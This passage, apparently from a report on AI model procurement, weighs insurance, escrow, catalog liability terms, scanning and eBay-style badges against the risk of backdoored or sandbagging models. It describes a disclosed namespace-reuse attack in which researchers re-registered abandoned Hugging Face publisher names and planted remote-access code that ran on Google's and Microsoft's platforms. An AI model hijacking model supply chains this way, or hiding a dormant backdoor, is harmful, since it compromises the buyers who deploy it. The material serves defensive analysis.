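Grossman made a similar point about burglar alarms. He could buy theft insurance from an insurer but not from the company that sold him the alarm. If the alarm company sold the insurance, the terms would reflect how well its alarms worked. An outside insurer could do the same by charging customers with better alarms less, but Grossman thought this was rare.

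Some insurers examine AI models. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has insured performance guarantees that AI developers give their customers, after assessing how well the models work. In 2025 the startup Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced cover for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected, and Armilla also evaluates a model before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company requires AIUC-1 certification as a condition of cover. Assessing a model's accuracy can help insurers price the risk of ordinary errors, but not the risk of backdoors.

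Other insurers are trying to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that lets them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks, so a company whose model contained a foreign government's backdoor might not be covered. Policies also commonly exclude harm the insured caused deliberately, so a seller's policy may not pay if the seller planted the backdoor.

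Buyers should check an existing insurance policy for gaps before relying on it. Reed Smith advises companies to compare their product liability, cyber and professional policies with the new EU rules. Those rules cover losses that older policies may leave out, such as corrupted data and psychological injury.

Insurers also face adverse selection. Suppose developers want insurance against the $100,000 payout in the first example, and 60% of them have sound models. If every failure is discovered, claims average $1,000 for a sound model and $20,000 for a tainted one, or $8,600 overall. Developers who know their models are sound may refuse to pay $8,600 to insure against a $1,000 expected loss. If they leave, the premium has to rise to $20,000. An insurer can prevent this only if it can tell the models apart, which requires the same imperfect tests that buyers use.

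A hidden behavior in a popular model could also lead to claims from thousands of companies at once. Insurers usually rely on most customers not having a loss in the same year, so they may limit how much cover they sell for any one model.

### Bonds and escrow

A buyer who doubts that the seller could pay a warranty claim can ask for escrow or a surety bond. In escrow, the seller deposits the money with a third party, who releases it to the buyer if the agreed failure occurs and returns it otherwise. With a surety bond, a financial company promises to pay the buyer if the failure occurs and then recovers the money from the seller. The company therefore has a reason to check the seller's finances, but not necessarily the seller's model.

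Both arrangements help when the seller has few assets, and escrow also works if the seller disappears. But the seller of a sound model has to set aside as much as the seller of a tainted one. If a $2 million deposit earns 5 percentage points less than the seller's other investments, it costs the seller $100,000 a year, as much as a sound model is worth in the lemons example. One deposit could cover many customers, but it might run out if they all claimed for the same backdoor.

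Making failures easier to prove would reduce the cost. If detailed records and a sealed copy of the model raised the share of failures that come to light from 5% to 50%, a $200,000 deposit would deter the seller just as well and cost $10,000 a year. The buyer could also hold back part of the price until an agreed date and pay it only if nobody had found a hidden behavior by then. This requires no separate deposit, but the buyer can't hold back more than the price, which may be small compared with the harm.

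## Buying through a catalog

Operators of model catalogs promise little about hidden behavior in their documents and leave most of the risk with the buyer. A buyer who can't get a useful warranty from a developer may hope for more from the catalog, because its operator often has more money than the developer and more customers to lose.

### Hugging Face's open hub

Almost anyone can list a model on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) require only that an account holder be at least 13 years old or a registered legal entity. Uploaders must not post anything misleading or unlawful, and the company can remove material at its discretion.

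According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file each time someone saves a change and warns visitors if any file looks unsafe. But KIberblick reports that the virus scan skips files larger than 2 gigabytes. Outside companies scan files too. Protect AI looks for dangerous code in pickle files and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. VirusTotal (2025), which checks files with many antivirus programs, has announced a collaboration with the site. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are harmless and some malicious ones are unmarked.

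Hugging Face doesn't promise that downloads are free of viruses, and it makes users solely responsible for any damage. It limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, or $50 for a free service, except in cases such as fraud or gross negligence. ConductAtlas' summary of the terms, *User Content License to Hugging Face*, also lists a 12-month cap. Customers must sue within a year of the event behind the claim. If a court counted that year from the download, a buyer could no longer sue Hugging Face over a backdoor that stayed dormant for more than a year.

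Hugging Face's content policy makes malicious code "subject to immediate action", according to ConductAtlas. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that anyone can report a model, which opens a public discussion on the model's page. The discussion alerts both other users and the attacker.

In the known cases, Hugging Face usually acted quickly once someone reported a model, but people could download it before then. The fake OpenAI privacy filter reached first place on the trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, partly because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the model had names that looked automatically generated. Another account had uploaded six models with a nearly identical malicious script 13 days before HiddenLayer's discovery.

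### Curated stores

Microsoft's catalog has more than 1,900 models. Microsoft hosts, evaluates and supports the ones it sells itself, under its own product terms. Most of the catalog comes from partners and the wider community, and these models are "typically validated by providers themselves". The provider's terms apply, and the provider usually handles support. This group includes hundreds of models from Hugging Face, so a customer who gets one through Microsoft may have little more protection than someone who downloads it directly from Hugging Face. Customers can ask Microsoft to add a model.

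Microsoft scans its highest-visibility models before release and notes this on the model card. The scanner comes from HiddenLayer and checks open models before they join Microsoft's curated collection, according to an article co-written by Dang, a HiddenLayer vice president. Because Microsoft chose the scanner, this avoids the conflict of interest in letting a seller pick its own certifier.

One of the checks is called "backdoor detection", but Microsoft's examples are hidden code and network calls. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malware as a separate problem from backdoors learned in training. For DeepSeek R1, Microsoft also had experts examine the source code and attack the system. Microsoft acknowledges that no scan catches everything and advises customers to rely above all on their own trust in the model's provider.

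Google's Model Garden offers models from Google, other companies and open-source developers, and lets customers run some Hugging Face models directly. A green check mark in Model Garden means Google has verified that the model can run on its platform (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*).

NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its catalog. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from many developers, and customers accept each developer's license terms along with Amazon's.

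| Mark | What it tells a buyer |
|---|---|
| "ok" beside a file on Hugging Face | A malware scan found nothing in that file |
| No mark beside a file on Hugging Face | The scan is waiting, running or has failed |
| Scan notice on a Microsoft model card | Microsoft had the model scanned for malicious code, software vulnerabilities and tampering |
| Green check mark in Google's Model Garden | The model can run on Google's platform |
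| NVIDIA's signature | NVIDIA signed this file and nobody has changed it since |

None of these marks rules out a backdoor in the weights, sandbagging or a misaligned disposition.

### How strangers could take over a publisher's name

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano, of Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, found that when a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the same name and post a different model at the old address. Any catalog or program that fetched the model by its address would then receive the new one.

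The researchers looked for models that Google and Microsoft still offered after the original publisher had left Hugging Face, and found several in each catalog. For each company, they registered an abandoned publisher name and uploaded a model containing code for remote access. When they deployed the model through the company's platform, they gained access to the system running it. On Google's platform, that system was an isolated environment with limited reach. On Microsoft's, they gained the permissions of the service running the model, which an attacker could have used to get into the customer's other systems. They removed the malicious code afterward.

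They also found models with abandoned publisher names on Kaggle, Google's data science site, and references to such models in thousands of open-source projects.

The takeover is harder to notice if the publisher moved its models to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so customers' software keeps working and nobody has a reason to update it. If a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and the software receives the stranger's model.

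Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans every day for models whose publisher has disappeared and blocks customers from deploying them. A stranger might still register a missing publisher's name between scans. The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but their article describes no similar fix by either company and says the risk remained in September 2025.

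Other software sites have faced the same attack, and some now block the reuse of retired names, according to a researcher at the software company Sonatype in Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*.

### Why operators may check too little

A catalog's operator attracts customers by offering many models and benefits from a reputation for safe ones. But it bears little of the loss when a bad model harms a customer, so it may skip checks that would be worth their cost.

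Suppose a scan costs $500 and catches 90% of backdoored models, and 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor. A certain model has 100 customers, each of whom would lose $100,000 if it had one. The expected loss that the scan prevents is

0.001 × 90% × 100 × $100,000 = $9,000

If the operator's liability is capped at $50 per customer, the scan saves it only $4.50 in expected claims. The operator would also lose business if the bad listing became public, but that loss would have to exceed about $551,000 for the scan to pay for itself. A scandal over a famous model would probably cost the most, which may be one reason Microsoft concentrates on its highest-visibility models.

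The cost of scanning also grows with the size of the catalog. At $500 per model, scanning Microsoft's 1,900 models would cost $950,000, while scanning the 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face would cost about $1.6 billion. An open hub therefore has to rely mainly on cheap automated checks.

Companies that a catalog operator depends on can change its incentives, but removing a model from one catalog does little for buyers who use another. Civitai, another site for sharing AI models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment processors. Users copied the models before they disappeared and posted them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

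### What badges did for sellers on eBay

No comparable study exists for model catalogs, but economists have measured how badges work on eBay, which introduced a "top-rated seller" badge in 2009 for sellers with good records. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2014) studied the badge's effect in the United Kingdom. It compared identical items that the same seller had listed at the same price with and without the badge, as sellers gained or lost it. This produced 1.6 million natural experiments involving nearly 23,000 sellers. Differences in the sellers' quality or prices can't easily explain the results, and the study also allowed for the better search positions that badged items received.

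The badge raised the chance of a sale by 7%. For an item with the median price of £14, it was worth as much to the seller as a price cut of £0.89. The effect depended on the market and the seller:

| Compared groups (25th and 75th percentiles) | Difference in the badge's effect |
|---|---|
| Categories with few badges, compared with many | About 50% larger |
| Markets with sales spread over many sellers, compared with few | Almost twice as large |
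| Sellers with short records, compared with long ones | 45% larger |

Elfenbein and colleagues suggest that buyers learn more from a badge in categories where sellers are less reliable, because few sellers there earn one. This suggests that a badge in a model catalog would tell buyers little if almost every listing had one, but could help a lot on a good model from an unknown developer.

Other forms of protection can replace a badge. Elfenbein and colleagues cite a study finding that eBay's badges mattered less in the United States after the company introduced a buyer protection program. But they also cite one in which a warranty for tractors sold online did not replace the seller's reputation. A catalog that promised to compensate its customers might therefore still need to tell them which developers to trust.

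### What happened when eBay raised the bar

eBay's top-rated badge replaced Powerseller, a badge that was easier to earn. On eBay's American site, the average share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) used this change to study how a stricter standard affects a market.

Three models worth $100,000, $60,000 and $20,000 illustrate the theory. Buyers see only whether each model has a badge. Under an easy standard, the best two qualify and each sell for their average value, $80,000, while the worst sells for $20,000. Under a strict standard, only the best qualifies. It sells for $100,000, and the other two sell for $40,000 each. Compared with the easy standard, the sellers of the best and worst models each receive $20,000 more, and the seller of the middle model receives $40,000 less. A stricter badge should therefore attract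 more sellers at both ends of the market and fewer in the middle.

Hui and colleagues tested this in about 400 product categories, comparing those that lost a large share of their badges with those that lost a smaller share. Almost all ratings on eBay are positive, so they measured quality by the share of all sales that received positive feedback. Under this measure, a sale with no feedback lowered the seller's score.

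In the first three months, categories with a 10% larger loss of badges had 1.2% more new sellers. This effect faded by the second half of the year, but new sellers' average quality stayed higher. The best fifth of entrants clearly got better. In the American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), Hui says the stricter badge also attracted more very poor sellers. The 2019 version of the study supports this less strongly, because its estimates for the lowest-quality entrants were not statistically significant.

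Among existing sellers, only those who lost the badge and regained it within three months improved significantly. Hui and colleagues roughly estimated that buyers were about 2% better off overall. Hui notes that an easier standard can be better where customers need only adequate service, as with a taxi ride. A catalog used by banks and hospitals probably has more reason to set a strict standard.

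These results apply to model catalogs only if the badge measures what buyers care about. eBay can count complaints about late or broken items, but customers may never notice a model's hidden behavior, so a badge based on the developer's sales record would be weak evidence that the model has none.

### Rules for a safer catalog

The incidents on Hugging Face and the commercial stores suggest five rules. Nobody has measured how much harm each would prevent.

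1. Approve an exact version, not a name. The takeovers worked because the catalogs fetched whatever was at the old address. If a buyer's software asks for a particular version and the stranger's repository doesn't contain it, the download fails. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend searching the company's code for model names, including in default settings and comments.
2. Scan again after every change, since an attacker can upload a harmless model and arm it later. A badge, like a certificate, should also show which version it covers and the date of the scan.
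3. Keep removal records public. Hugging Face publishes the takedown notices it receives, but such a collection may omit models that it removes after its own scans. A useful record would give the reason for each removal and the hash of every bad file, so that other catalogs could find copies.
4. Notify everyone who downloaded a bad model. A store that charges customers for running models knows whom to contact. Hugging Face lets people download most public models without an account, so it can't reach them all. It could instead publish a list of bad hashes that loading software checks automatically.
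5. Never give a retired publisher's name to someone else. Old software may still depend on it.

A buyer can follow the first two rules on its own, but needs the operator's help with the others. A large customer could ask for that help in its contract.

### The cost to new and small developers

Stricter checks can also keep out good models. If a scanner wrongly flags 5% of sound models, it would flag about 95 in a catalog of 1,900 and about 164,000 on Hugging Face. A large developer can probably get a mistake corrected quickly, while someone who posts models in their spare time may lose users or give up. Catalog operators therefore need to give developers a quick way to appeal.

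Badges that depend on past sales are another barrier. eBay's top-rated badge required at least 100 transactions and $3,000 in sales over the previous year, although sellers with short records benefited most from the badge. The study of the stricter badge found that more sellers entered, but 87% of them were existing eBay sellers moving into a new category. Results were similar for sellers new to the site, but a developer with no record anywhere may still find it hard to start.

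One remedy is an intermediate badge that depends less on the seller's history. *From High Bar to Uneven Bars* (Hui, Liu and Zhang, 2023) studies a field experiment in which a large online marketplace introduced such a badge. A model catalog could go further and base a badge on an examination of the model itself, whoever made it. The catalog's operator could pay for some of these examinations, since it also gains from a wider choice of good models.

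### Approved lists in government procurement

Governments face the same choice when they decide which products their agencies may buy. The US program FedRAMP assesses the security of cloud services so that many agencies can reuse one assessment. For national security systems, agencies generally must choose security products from a list of those that have passed an evaluation, often under Common Criteria.

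Catalogs that require an examination spread its cost over many buyers and give sellers a strong reason to pass. They can also protect established suppliers. A $200,000 examination costs a developer $20 per customer if it has 10,000 customers, but $4,000 per customer if it has 50. The small developer may decide not to apply, even if its model is better.

Using suppliers' past performance raises a similar concern. Hui and colleagues report that US senators and the European Union worried that this practice could keep new and small businesses out of government contracts. A US government watchdog examined dozens of purchasing decisions, but its report was largely inconclusive.

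An agency that makes an approved list of AI models should name exact versions and set an expiry date for each entry. It could also pay for small developers' examinations, or let them supply models for low-risk uses first. A buyer outside government can use the list as a starting point, but should check what the agency tested.
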